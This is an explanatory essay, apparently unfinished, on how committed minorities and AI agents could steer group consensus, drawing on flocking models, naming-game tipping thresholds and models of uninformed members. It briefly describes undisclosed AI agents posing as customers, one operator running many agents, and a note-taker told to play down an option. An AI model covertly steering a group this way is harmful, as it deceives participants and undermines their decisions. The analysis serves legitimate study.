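# How a Few AI Participants Could Steer Consensus in Human Groups

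## Groups, minorities and AI participants

Collective decision-making is how a group whose members start with different preferences settles on one action. Biologists study it in fish, insects and herds, and political scientists in committees and juries. Writers in both fields have argued that a few determined members can decide for the whole group. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can read, write and act with little supervision, have begun to join human groups, so the question now applies to them too.

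A committee of eleven might have to choose between two suppliers, with six members mildly preferring supplier A and five strongly preferring supplier B. A would win a vote, however strongly anyone felt. But this committee rarely votes and instead talks until nobody objects. The five keep arguing for B, two of the six decide the matter isn't worth another hour, and the chair records B as the choice. If four colleagues with no view on suppliers joined the meeting and tended to side with the majority, they might support either group, depending on which seemed larger to them. An AI agent could also be on the call, answering questions and drafting the minutes.

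Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, used the same six-to-five split in simulations and with schooling fish. They found that a stubborn minority of five could lead the majority of six until enough members without a preference joined. The effect of an AI agent on such a group is less settled and depends first on how the group makes decisions.

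### Settling a question without a vote

A group reaches consensus when it settles on one option, with or without a formal vote. *Consensus Decisions* (Conradt, Roper and List, 2010), a review of research on animals, points out that members may comply only to keep the group together, and that they need not have equal influence on the collective choice. The review uses the term "aggregation rule" for how individual choices become the group's choice. If x₁ to xₙ are the choices of the n members, the rule is a function f(x₁, …, xₙ) whose value is the option the group adopts. Majority voting is one such function, and dictatorship, where f returns the choice of one particular member, is another.

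A group that counts votes picks its f beforehand, but in a group that settles by mutual adjustment, the rule emerges from how members respond to each other. Conradt and colleagues report that in models of such self-organised groups, something like majority rule can emerge when all members follow the same local habits. When some members act more independently of their neighbours than the rest do, they gain more influence over the decision because they give way less.

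Suppose one person starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 and in each round moves halfway towards another person, who stays at 10. After three rounds the accommodating person is at 8.75, and the two are converging on the stubborn person's opening position rather than on 5, the average of their opening positions. In larger groups, copying also makes early leads grow. Sumpter and Pratt, in *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, describe how each animal becomes more likely to choose an option as more of the others commit to it. Free-ranging goats appear to agree on a direction of travel in roughly this way, according to *Consensus of travel direction is achieved by simple copying, not voting*.

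Groups often decide without a vote even when they could hold one. Pritzlaff-Scheele (2017), in *Between “Apparent Unanimity” and Majority Vote*, studied recordings of German political committees and university faculty boards. Discussion of an item typically ended with the chair remarking that everyone seemed to agree, while the others nodded or wrote the result down. Pritzlaff-Scheele calls this apparent unanimity. Members may stay silent because they dislike part of the decision but do not think it worth a fight, or because they feel pressure from the group. These reasons are hard to tell apart by watching real committees, so the same research programme also ran face-to-face experiments. Groups of five that were asked to decide unanimously settled parts of the task by majority vote, and still regarded the whole result as unanimous.

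Some organisations avoid deciding by vote as a matter of principle. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no fixed membership and so cannot say who would get a vote. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) explains that requiring unanimity would let "a single intransigent person" stop everything, so the chair of a working group looks for rough consensus, meaning that every objection has had a real answer even if the objector remains unhappy. The number of people on each side does not settle the matter. If a handful of participants warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers them, a hundred messages of support do not amount to consensus.

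A consensus process is open to influence from a determined few partly by design, because the few may be right. This becomes a problem when they are determined but have no argument, and no chair checks whether they have one. Voting gives some protection. *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks* notes that majority and plurality voting reach a result more efficiently than a unanimity rule and reduce the risk of dictatorship. But participants can still change the result of a vote by changing minds during the discussion beforehand, and anyone who can bring in more voters can win it.

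### Informed, uninformed, opinionated, committed

An informed member has information or a preference about the options, and the other members may not be able to tell who is informed. The term is broader here than in everyday speech, since it covers both a committee member who dealt with supplier B in a previous job and one who merely likes B's sales representative.

An uninformed member has no preference between the options or does not know how they differ, like a new colleague who has never heard of either supplier. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making* extends the term to members who know the facts but have no strong preference, so it also covers an accountant who has read both bids and considers them equally good. Most people at most meetings may be uninformed in this sense.

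Preference strength, which modellers write as ω (omega), is the weight a member gives to its own preference relative to its neighbours' influence. An opinionated minority is the smaller of two opposed camps, and it holds its preference more strongly than the larger camp holds its own. The five who want supplier B are an opinionated minority, and enough pressure, patience or a good enough counter-offer might still change their minds. A committed minority consists of members who never change their position whatever the others do, such as Resnick's participant who keeps saying no.

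### What gives a minority its influence

Sometimes a minority knows more than the rest of the group. In a honeybee swarm, a few hundred scouts choose the nest site for everyone, and since all the bees want the best site, no bee loses by following them. Conradt and colleagues contrast this with decisions where interests conflict, as when female ungulates with young prefer safer but poorer grazing than the males do. In those decisions, the rest of the group loses something by following the few.

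Even when members' interests agree, how much weight the more knowledgeable should get depends on how much members differ in reliability. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, shows that if members judge independently between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. With eleven members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if some members are much more reliable than others, giving their votes extra weight can be more accurate than a plain majority.

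Refusing to compromise influences a group in a different way, because it adds nothing to what the group knows. Couzin and colleagues attribute its influence to "biasing the perceived consensus". Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power* explains that everyone tends to follow what looks like the predominant view, and people who will not compromise make their own view look more predominant than it is. The six on the committee hear B praised all afternoon and lose track of how many of them there are.

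A minority can also appear larger than it is by adding voices. Resnick imagines an objector who has lost the argument and recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages of support. When the chair asks each of them whether they have anything new to say, none of them replies. Stubbornness and recruitment both distort members' sense of how many people hold each view. A headcount would show that the stubborn five are only five people, but it would favor the recruiter. The chair's question works against both tactics if the minority has no good answer to it, and it does not harm a minority with real information.

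### How AI enters a group

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, expect AI's role in human groups to range from assistive tool to participating member. An agent's role determines which of the routes to influence it can use.

An AI participant is an AI agent that takes part in a group's exchange as a member, whether or not the others know it is an AI. If they know, it is an open member. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025 and gave it voting rights. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Such seats are still rare. A group's agent share is the proportion of its members that are AI agents. If one agent joined the committee of eleven, the agent share would be one in twelve.

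An undisclosed AI member takes part in a group while the others assume it is a person or have no way of knowing. One could easily join an open mailing list like the IETF's, where anyone can post. Researchers also create this condition on purpose. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired people and agents anonymously in a game of describing shapes.

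An AI facilitator moderates, summarises or prompts a discussion without having a say in it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes a version of its Claude model that joins a video call in plain view, answers questions when asked, and writes the notes, action items and recap. Such clerical work can shape the outcome when a group decides by not objecting, because the AI's wording of the summary can become the decision. One fund-services executive told Birchall that some boards have reportedly gone beyond facilitation and used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally up to the chair.

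Finally, AI can act as a private adviser to several members at once. Executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use an AI agent for analysis before high-level meetings. People can also consult AI during a meeting, and Google (2026) moved the box for questioning its Gemini assistant to a more prominent place in the Meet call window. A private adviser may matter more than an AI agent that takes part in the discussion. If the eleven members in the earlier example, who are each right 60% of the time, all adopt the answer of one adviser who is also right 60% of the time, the group is right only 60% of the time and loses the benefit of combining eleven judgments. To the members, it still looks like eleven people agreeing. A board recruiter in Birchall's article has a similar concern, that AI could become a new source of groupthink.

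### Whether AI agents are unusual members

People already argue, refuse to change their minds and recruit their friends. AI agents are worth studying separately only if they do these things differently, and there are four traits to check for differences.

Persistence is the least clear of them. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that all ten language models studied tended to follow the majority, though less so in larger groups. Chen and colleagues, however, found their agents' wording comparatively stable from round to round. Agents also don't get tired or want to go home, which could help them hold out, and an operator can instruct them either to hold out or to follow the majority. The question is therefore which agents hold out, and under what conditions.

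An AI agent can reply at length to every message on a mailing list within seconds. If people judge what the group thinks partly by how often they hear an opinion, the agent's many replies could greatly affect their judgment, though people might instead learn to skim them.

Two agents built on the same model may have the same opinion because they share training. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the opinion is correct, but other members might well treat it as strong evidence. The shared opinion is also hard to predict from one agent alone. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes research in which populations built from the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes purely because one population was larger.

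The last trait is that one operator can hold several seats. Resnick's objector had to persuade a hundred colleagues to write in, but someone running a hundred agents would not have to persuade anyone. The agents could also reply fluently when the chair asked for their reasons, whereas the recruits stayed silent. It is unclear how much this weakens a safeguard that relies on asking for reasons.

### Steering with and without intent

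Steering is a change in a group's decision caused by one or a few participants, whether or not anyone intended it. The familiar case is deliberate manipulation, such as when a supplier slips five agents posing as customers into an online consultation, or a member instructs the note-taking agent to play down supplier A.

AI can steer a group's decision without anyone intending it, even when the group's members and the company that built the AI all act reasonably. An AI note-taker might shorten "fine, if the price holds" to "agreed", which drops the condition from the record. Or several members might consult the same assistant the night before a meeting and arrive favouring the same option.

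Influence can also be deliberate without being manipulative. In Birchall's article, a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal. If the rest of the board knows, this is an ordinary way of getting a second opinion. Whether influence is manipulative matters mostly for choosing remedies, since a committee can end up with the wrong supplier either way. Rules on disclosure and impersonation are aimed at the supplier with five fake customers and would do little about the careless summary.

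### Kinds of evidence

A participant has steered a group if the group would have decided differently without it. All evidence of steering therefore needs a comparison. Some kinds of evidence provide a better comparison than others, so we consider each kind separately.

Mathematical models can rerun the same group thousands of times with one member changed. They show exactly what follows from their assumptions, but not whether real group members satisfy them. Animal experiments test the predictions on living groups under close control, but animals such as fish do not give reasons for their choices. Experiments with people include language and argument, but this makes them harder to connect with the animal work. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* notes that researchers have usually studied human and animal decisions in very different contexts, which makes it difficult to apply a mechanism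 found in one to the other.

Experiments that mix people and AI agents address the question most directly, but they tend to use short, artificial tasks and models that soon become outdated. Simulations made up entirely of AI agents cost little to run and can be very large, but they are poor evidence about people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that agents standing in for human participants reached more agreement than the humans had, possibly in part because the agents almost never stayed silent. Cases outside the laboratory have real stakes but usually lack a comparison. For example, SKAI voted on every item at its first board meeting, according to the fund's chief executive, but the meeting cannot be rerun without SKAI to see what difference it made.

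## Mathematical models of how a few members lead a group

Researchers have used movement models and opinion models to study how a few members lead a group. In a movement model, the members travel together, and the group's decision is the direction it takes. In an opinion model, each member favours an option, such as A or B, and may switch after talking to someone. Movement models mainly explain how members with a preference lead others who have none, while opinion models suit cases where stubborn members must win over people who disagree.

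### One step of the 2005 movement model

Couzin, Krause and colleagues introduced the standard movement model in 2005 in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*. They wanted to know how an animal that knows the way to food can lead a shoal when it cannot signal and the others cannot tell that it knows anything. They simulated groups of N members, each with a position, a direction and a speed. Each member chose a new direction every fifth of a second.

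Avoiding collisions takes priority. If any neighbours are within a minimum distance, member i turns away from them. With cᵢ as the position of member i, and a sum over those neighbours j, the direction it wants to take is

dᵢ = −Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / |cⱼ − cᵢ|

Each term is an arrow of length one from member i towards a neighbour, and the minus sign turns the total around. If nobody is that close, the member responds instead to all neighbours within a wider range, six times the minimum distance in these simulations:

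dᵢ = Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / |cⱼ − cᵢ| + Σ vⱼ / |vⱼ|

The first sum draws the member towards its neighbours (attraction), and the second turns it towards their directions of travel, vⱼ (alignment). Scaling the total to length one gives the social direction, d̂ᵢ.

An uninformed member heads in the social direction, give or take a small random error. An informed member also has a preferred direction gᵢ, another arrow of length one, which might point towards food. It combines the two:

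dᵢ′ = (d̂ᵢ + ωgᵢ) / |d̂ᵢ + ωgᵢ|

Here ω is the preference strength. At ω = 0 the member ignores its own preference, at ω = 1 it gives the preference and the social direction equal weight, and above 1 it gives the preference more weight.

Suppose a member's neighbours pull it towards 0° but it prefers 90°. The social direction is the vector (1, 0) and the preference is (0, 1). If the preference has weight ω = 0.5, the two add up to (1, 0.5). Dividing by the length of that vector, about 1.12, gives (0.89, 0.45), a heading of about 27°. With ω = 1 the heading is 45°. With ω = 2, the member gives its preference twice the weight of the social direction, but its heading is about 63°, still about 27° short of the direction it prefers.

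The division in the last equation gives every arrow a length of one, so a member with a strong preference counts for no more in its neighbours' sums than any other member does. It can influence them only through the direction it heads in.

### Why followers need not know who is informed

Suppose an uninformed member has ten neighbours in range, nine heading towards 0° and one, the informed member, heading towards 27°. Ignoring attraction, their headings as unit vectors add up to (9.89, 0.45), which points to about 2.6°. The follower turns to that heading without singling anyone out. If the other followers do the same, the informed member's social direction in the next step is 2.6° and its own heading moves to about 29°, which pulls the followers a little further. Random errors go both ways and largely cancel, but the informed member always pulls the same way, so the group gradually turns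 towards its preferred direction.

Leadership of this kind needs no rank, signal or reputation. Couzin and colleagues point out that informed members do not even have to know whether the group contains other informed members. In the simulations, informed members tended to end up at the front as a result of the rules, without being assigned that position.

The researchers measured a group's accuracy by how closely it kept to the preferred direction over 400 runs. Accuracy rose with the informed proportion and then levelled off. It levelled off sooner in larger groups, so they needed a smaller informed proportion to reach a given accuracy. The researchers compare this with honeybee swarms, where only about 5% of the bees are scouts. A large group may still need a greater number of informed members than a small one. The finding also means that a small proportion of leaders would find it harder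 to steer a committee of eleven than a crowd, at least if alignment is their only means of influence.

### Pushing harder can split the group

In simulated groups of 50, raising the informed members' ω made little difference when one, ten or 25 members were informed. A single informed member had little influence even with a high ω, and ten could lead without one. With five informed members, a higher ω made the group much more accurate, but it also made the group more likely to split, as the informed members left the others behind.

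A quite different movement model produces the same trade-off. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) simulated 50 members who prefer moves that keep the widest variety of views open to them in the near future, which tends to keep them in the group. Some members had a preferred direction. The group split more often when these preferences were stronger, differed more from the group's current course, or were shared by more members. Members with moderate preferences took some of the others along when they left, while those with very strong preferences left alone. Turley and Turner infer that the optimal "pushiness" is just short of the point where the group splits, and that it is lower when the leaders want a bigger change of course.

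They also found that the number of neighbours each member attends to matters. When they added a rule that members align with their four nearest neighbours, informed camps of five broke away much more readily than camps of three. All four of a member's nearest neighbours can belong to its own camp in a camp of five, but in a camp of three at least two must be outsiders, who draw it back towards the rest of the group. A faction in a human group may likewise become harder to reach once it is large enough for its members to attend only to each other, though nobody has measured how many others a committee member attends to.

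Whether leaders can guide a group also depends on how they respond to the other members. *The impact of different degrees of leadership on collective navigation* (2024) compared three types of simulated leader: those who ignored the rest of the group, those who stayed close to their neighbours, and those who stayed close and also adjusted their direction to them. Leaders who ignored the others eventually split the group, while the other two types guided it reliably. In these models, leaders therefore need to respond to their followers to avoid leaving them behind.

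### Two camps with different directions

Couzin and colleagues next gave two sets of informed members different preferred directions, in groups of 100. With five informed members on each side, the group took the average of the two directions when they were close together and chose one at random when they were far apart. With six on one side and five on the other, and directions far enough apart, the group followed the six, even though no member knew which camp was larger. The other 89 members had no preference, and later models show that such members affect the outcome when two camps conflict.

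The researchers then let the strength of each member's preference change with its success. A member moving roughly the way it wanted became more insistent, while one that was not gradually lost its preference and could lose it entirely. With this feedback, the larger camp could win outright even when the two directions were closer together, because the smaller camp gave up, which a committed minority by definition does not do.

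Many animals seem to average their options when the difference between them is small and choose one when it is large. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes this pattern in groups of many species, but adds that a group facing a large difference may also split. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) derived a similar switch for a single animal approaching two targets. In their model, the animal heads between the targets until the angle between them reaches a critical value, then suddenly picks one. Just before the switch, a very small difference between the options can determine which one it picks. The critical angle was about 110° in flies and 90° in locusts. A committee can average two budgets but not two suppliers, so choosing a supplier is more like approaching targets at a wide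 angle, and a small push just before the committee decides might have a large effect.

In another test, two camps of ten had preferred directions 100° apart, but the members of one camp were each slightly wrong about theirs. The group tended to follow the more accurate camp. The model responds to agreement within a camp rather than to how much its members know, and members who are unsure point in slightly different directions, so they partly cancel each other out. A camp whose members all made the same mistake would not be weakened in this way, and agents built on one language model could easily be such a camp.

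All these contests gave the two camps equal preference strength. Pearce and Giomi (2015), in *Linear response to leadership, effective temperature and decision making in flocks*, varied it. In their simulated flock each member takes the average direction of those nearby, and each leader adds a small fixed turn φ of its own. The flock's rate of turning depended only on φ multiplied by the number of leaders, so doubling the leaders had the same effect as doubling how sharply each one turned. With two opposed camps, the two products simply added up, with opposite signs:

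τ = φ₁N₁ + φ₂N₂

A smaller camp can therefore overrule a larger one. If the rule held for the committee of eleven, the five supporters of supplier B would outweigh the six supporters of A once each of them pushed more than 1.2 times as hard as each supporter of A. Real committees are unlikely to follow the rule exactly, but the calculation shows that a small advantage in insistence could offset a majority of one.

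### The naming game

In the movement models, leaders who ignore everyone lose their followers. Members cannot leave in the opinion models, which makes complete inflexibility far more powerful. The opinion models are therefore closer to a committee that must return one answer than to a mailing list whose subscribers can leave.

The opinion model that researchers most often use to study committed minorities is the naming game. It began as an account of how conventions arise, a convention being a shared way of naming or doing something that holds because others follow it. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* set out the minimal version in 2006. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, gives its rules for a population that has to agree on a name for some object:

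- At each step, chance picks a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says one of the names on its list, chosen at random, or invents one if its list is empty.
- If the hearer already has that name, the exchange succeeds, and both of them delete every other name from their lists.
- If the hearer does not have it, the exchange fails, and the hearer adds the name to its list.

Everyone begins with an empty list. In a population of 2,000, the members at first invent about a thousand different names and rarely understand each other. As the names spread, the lists begin to overlap, and the population settles quite abruptly on a single name. No member leads this process or prefers a particular name.

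In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) added members who do have a preference. They reduced the game to two options, A and B, so that each member holds A, B or both. A fraction p of the members, the committed minority, hold A, and everyone else starts with B. The committed members speak and listen like the others, but nothing they hear changes what they hold.

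When every member can talk to every other, p has to reach 9.79%, usually rounded to 10%, for everyone else to end up with A. Below this critical mass, the time the group takes to switch grows exponentially with its size, so a large group practically never switches. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

### Why there is a threshold

A member who holds B and hears A once then holds both options. The next successful exchange decides which one the member keeps. When A is rare, most members who hold both soon talk to a B holder and return to B. When A is more common, more of them hear A a second time, become A holders and lead others to hold both. Conversion therefore becomes self-reinforcing only once A is common enough.

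Xie and colleagues expressed this as a pair of equations for a very large group. Let nᴬ and nᴮ be the fractions of uncommitted members who hold only A or only B, and nᴬᴮ the fraction who hold both. The fraction holding B changes at the rate

dnᴮ/dt = −nᴬnᴮ − pnᴮ + nᴬᴮnᴮ + (nᴬᴮ)²

The two negative terms represent B holders who start to waver after hearing A from a convert or a committed member. The positive terms represent the net gain from waverers who return to B after talking to B holders or to each other. For small p, these flows balance at a point where most of the group still holds B, and the group returns to that point after a small disturbance.

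The model also has an unstable balance point. If A's support passes this point, the group moves all the way to A and does not return. With no committed members, the point is where A and B each have about 38% support and the rest of the group holds both. As p grows, the resting point and the unstable point move towards each other. When p reaches 9.79%, they meet and disappear, so nothing holds the group at B any longer.

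The change is sudden, and the majority has little warning of it. Just below the critical mass, about 65% of the group still hold only B and fewer than 10% are converts to A, so a poll would show a comfortable majority for B. A slightly larger committed minority would bring B's support down to zero.

The threshold is sharp only in large groups. Even below it, chance will eventually bring any finite group to agree on A, because agreement on A is the only state the group can never leave. The wait is practically endless only when the population is large. In a committee of eleven, where a single committed member already makes up 9% of the group, a few chance exchanges in A's favor might be enough to produce that agreement. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many stubborn people, or agents, a small meeting can safely include.

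### What moves the threshold

Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, calculated that the critical mass falls from about 10% when everyone can talk to everyone to about 5% when members have four contacts on average. In such sparse networks, neighbours tend to share an opinion and form blocks, and only members at the edge of a block hold both options. The critical mass is probably lower because some members happen to have several committed people among their few contacts, and these members convert first and start a block. A well-connected group is harder to tip, but it tips faster once the committed minority exceeds the critical mass.

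The critical mass also depends on the rules of conversation. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts it at about 7% when only the hearer, not the speaker, updates after a successful exchange. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that a smaller committed minority is enough when the uncommitted members are divided among many options. On this account, a committee with eight candidate suppliers and no favourite would be easier to capture than one that has already settled on a choice.

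The lowest figure comes from a version in which members talk in groups instead of pairs. In a simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), one committed member in a population of 327, or 0.3%, overturned the convention when members did not always accept an agreement their group had reached. Imperfect acceptance presumably makes the majority less able to bring waverers back, while the committed member never wavers. This was a single illustrative run with a chosen setting, so it shows that such a takeover is possible in the model, but not how often to expect one.

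The threshold is higher when the opposing view also has committed members. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) gave B its own committed camp in *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups*. On a network of 200 members with six contacts each on average, committed camps of 10% each left B, the initial majority, in control for as long as the simulation ran. With A's camp at 12.5% and B's still at 10%, the group went over to A within 250 steps. The lead A needs shrinks as B's camp grows. When every member can talk to every other, it reaches zero once B's camp is 16.23% of the group. If either camp is larger than that, there is no sudden tipping, and each additional committed member brings only a gradual gain. A group with committed members on both sides can never agree completely.

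Estimates of the threshold vary widely. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives 10% to 40% for naming games in which members differ in how committed they are. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports figures from 3.5% to 40% across models and observations, and an experiment with people found about 25%. The existence of a threshold is more robust than its value. A threshold still appeared when Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, let members favour one option when speaking and cling to it when listening.

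Even so, the threshold depends on members needing more than one exchange to convert. In the voter model, an older opinion model, a member copies a random neighbour. Xie and colleagues note that this model shows no sudden transition as the sizes of two committed camps change. With six members committed to A and five to B, support for A would hover around six elevenths. Whether a real group has a tipping point therefore depends on how its members change their minds, which the models assume and do not test.

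### What the models assume about followers

Followers in these models respond to everyone in the same way, regardless of expertise, rank or a history of bad advice. Labelling one member as an AI would make no difference, because no rule refers to the label. People in a meeting usually know who is speaking, which could weaken the influence of a stubborn member whom nobody trusts, or strengthen that of one with a reputation for being right.

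Followers also do not know how many members are on each side, whereas people talking in a group can find out at any time with a show of hands.

The models also leave out reasons. An option is a direction or a letter, and a member with a good argument for it has the same influence as one with none. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Opinion dynamics* that traditional models have largely left aside the complex opinions people express in text. An objection such as "supplier B has missed its last three deliveries" can change ten minds at once, and a poor answer to it can lose them again. A naming game has no equivalent of the IETF chair asking whether an objector has anything new to say. A minority could therefore be much stronger or much weaker than its size suggests, depending on whether it has a good argument.

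The naming game assumes that people face no penalty for changing their minds. Xie and colleagues say that their version suits situations where switching is easy, or where people change without deliberating. The assumption is plausible for slang or the name of a file format, but less so for a manager who has defended supplier A in writing, and members like that should raise the critical mass. It may be close to the truth for matters that nobody cares about much, which make up a good part of most agendas.

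Finally, committed members in the naming game speak no more often than others. In real meetings, some people talk far more than their share, and an AI participant could answer every message. One agent in a group of twenty is 5% of the members, but if it speaks three times as often as each of the others, it supplies about 14% of what the group hears, which is above the theoretical critical mass. Timing may also matter. In *The Effects of Communication Burstiness on Consensus Formation and Tipping Points* (2016), one of two camps could dominate when they differed in how unevenly they spread their messages over time. People may discount a member who talks constantly, but the simulated followers cannot.

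## Mathematical models of how uninformed members restore majority control

In all three models in a 2011 paper by Couzin and colleagues, adding uninformed members, who have no preference of their own, can return control to the majority. Several theorists cited in the paper had expected such members to make a group easier to capture, because they would follow whoever pushed hardest. The result depends on how members copy one another, and later models with different copying rules do not always reproduce it.

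### Six against five in the spatial model

The spatial model keeps the 2005 movement rules, but the group must now reach one of two targets, and each informed member's preferred direction points to its camp's target. Six members prefer one target with strength ω = 0.3, and five prefer the other. The researchers ran each setting 20,000 times and recorded how often the group reached the majority's target, excluding the infrequent runs in which the group split.

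With ω at 0.3 in both camps, the majority of six usually won. As the researchers raised the minority's ω towards 0.5, the minority of five won more often, until it decided where the group went. They then held the minority's ω at 0.40 or 0.42, where the five would normally win, and added members with an ω of about zero, which returned control to the majority. The simulations predicted a large effect from only five or ten uninformed members, a number small enough for the team to test with fish.

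The effect peaked and then slowly faded as the number of uninformed members rose towards 100. By then random errors dominated, and the uninformed members did not amplify the majority's small lead or give the minority much support. This is probably because most members of such a large group have mainly uninformed neighbours, so few ever align directly with an informed member.

### The network model and the convention game

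It is hard to tell which part of a spatial simulation produces the result, so Couzin and colleagues built two simpler models that leave out space. In these models, each member just holds one of two opinions.

Couzin and colleagues adapted one of their models from *Adaptive-network models of swarm dynamics* (Huepe, Zschaler and colleagues, 2010), which describes locusts marching around a ring-shaped arena. Each locust is a point in a network and heads either clockwise or anticlockwise. Links between locusts form and break at random as the animals meet and part, and a locust may turn round in response to those it is linked to. Couzin and colleagues gave some members preferences, which made them slower to abandon the option they favoured. As they increased the density of uninformed members, the outcome switched sharply from the minority's option to the majority's.

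The underlying change is a saddle-node bifurcation. The state of the group is like a ball on a hilly surface, rolling down to the nearest low point. With few uninformed members, the surface has a single valley, at the minority's option, and the ball ends up there wherever it starts. Adding uninformed members gradually reshapes the surface until, at a certain density, a second valley appears at the majority's option, along with a ridge between the two. The ridge is the undecided state, where the ball can balance until the slightest push sends it down one side. At the tipping point in the naming game, the reverse happens, and a valley and a ridge meet and disappear.

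The old valley remains when the new one appears, so just past the bifurcation, a group that already leans heavily towards the minority's option can stay there. Four neutral colleagues who attend the supplier meeting from the start might help the majority more than four who arrive after the group has begun to favour B.

Couzin and colleagues based the other simple model, a convention game, on the economist Peyton Young's work on how conventions take hold. Members tend to adopt whatever seems to be the usual choice, which makes it more common, but members with strong preferences resist doing so. Adding uninformed members again helps the majority. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the research, this happens because uninformed members respond quickly to differences in numbers, which curbs the influence of forceful individuals.

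In the network model of Couzin and colleagues, whether uninformed members change the winner depends on the relative sizes of the two camps and the relative strength of their preferences. If the minority is only slightly more stubborn than the majority, or much smaller, the majority wins with or without uninformed members. A minority that is stubborn enough wins however many uninformed members join. Uninformed members change the winner only between these extremes, a range that is large in this model. Nobody knows how often real committees fall within it, because finding out would require measuring how strongly each side holds its preference.

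### Why plain averaging leaves uninformed members without influence

In a model where members average their views, diluting the stubborn minority with uninformed members is not enough to restore majority control.

Let +1 stand for full support for supplier A and −1 for full support for supplier B. Member i starts with the view uᵢ and keeps returning to it with weight λᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the weight goes to the group's mean view, m. When the views stop changing, each member's view is

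xᵢ = λᵢuᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)m

Adding up this equation for all n members gives nm on the left, because the views add up to n times their mean. On the right it gives Σλᵢuᵢ + nm − mΣλᵢ. The two nm terms cancel, which leaves

m = Σλᵢuᵢ / Σλᵢ

An uninformed member has λ = 0 and adds nothing to either sum. Suppose the six supporters of A have λ = 0.30 and the five supporters of B have λ = 0.42. The numerator is 6 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.42 = −0.30, and the denominator is 1.80 + 2.10 = 3.90. The group settles at about −0.08, slightly on B's side, however many uninformed members join.

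Uninformed members do slow the group down. If everyone updates once per round, the mean closes about 35% of its remaining distance to −0.08 each round with no uninformed members and about 19% with ten. Under plain averaging, uninformed members can also make the stubborn minority's option, B, win a vote. The ten end up at −0.08 too, since they have no view of their own to return to. If the chair then called a vote, they would all lean towards B, which would win by 15 votes to six. Without them, A would have won by six votes to five.

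The weight λ differs from ω in the spatial model, although their values are similar. λ is a share of a member's final view, so it cannot exceed 1. ω multiplies a vector that the member adds to the social direction before rescaling the total, and it has no upper limit.

The rescaling also makes the spatial model respond differently to the number of neighbours heading each way. Suppose the targets lie in opposite directions, and an uninformed member has six neighbours heading for A and five heading for B. If only alignment counts, the eleven arrows add up to a single arrow towards A, so a lead of one neighbour is enough to send the member straight towards A.

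When the targets are closer together, the member heads somewhere between them, and the group needs more feedback to choose one. Sridhar and colleagues tested groups with equal numbers preferring each target and found that models that only average directions fail to reproduce the choices animal groups make between separate targets. In simulated flocks, position is one source of feedback, because a losing camp drifts to the back, where it has less influence.

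### Copying the more common option

Uninformed members favour the larger camp through conformist copying, which means adopting the locally more common option with a probability greater than its share. If 55% of a group supports A and an uninformed member instead copies one person at random, the chance of copying A is 55%. This linear copying leaves the split unchanged on average.

Now suppose the member asks three people chosen at random and copies the majority among them. If A's share is x, all three support A with probability x³, and exactly two of them do with probability 3x²(1 − x). The chance of adopting A is the sum of these, which simplifies to

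x²(3 − 2x)

For x = 0.55 this is about 57.5%. If every member of a large group copied this way, A's support would rise from 55% to 57.5% in one round, to 61% in the next, and to 98% after seven rounds. The formula is the same for both options, so support of 45% would fall to 42.5%.

Under this rule, the outcome also depends on the number of uninformed members. Suppose the six informed supporters of A and their five opponents never change their minds, while the uninformed members start evenly split and repeatedly copy the majority of three people sampled from the whole group. With ten uninformed members, about six settle on A. With 30, about 27 do, because they mostly sample one another and build on the small lead that A's extra supporter gave it. If each uninformed member instead copied one random person, their average split would settle at six to five, matching the informed members, regardless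 of how many uninformed members there were.

The locust model gives the same result by another route. In Huepe and colleagues' equation, the share of right-goers, [R], changes at the rate

d[R]/dt = q([L] − [R]) + w₃([RLR] − [LRL])

Here q is the rate at which locusts turn round spontaneously, which pulls the group towards an even split. [RLR] is the density of left-goers linked to two right-goers, and [LRL] is the reverse. The weight w₃ sets how readily a locust turns when two neighbours are heading the other way. A locust in the model can also turn because of a single opposing neighbour, but the equation omits this because either locust in such a pair is equally likely to turn, so the changes cancel out. Huepe and colleagues conclude that groups need interactions among three animals to settle on a common direction.

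Conformist copying amplifies the opinions that members express, which may differ from the ones they started with. If two of the six supporters of A have given in to save time, an uninformed colleague sees seven people for B and four for A, and strengthens B by copying the more common option. Uninformed members therefore protect a majority best while its members are still saying what they want.

### When conformity is too strong

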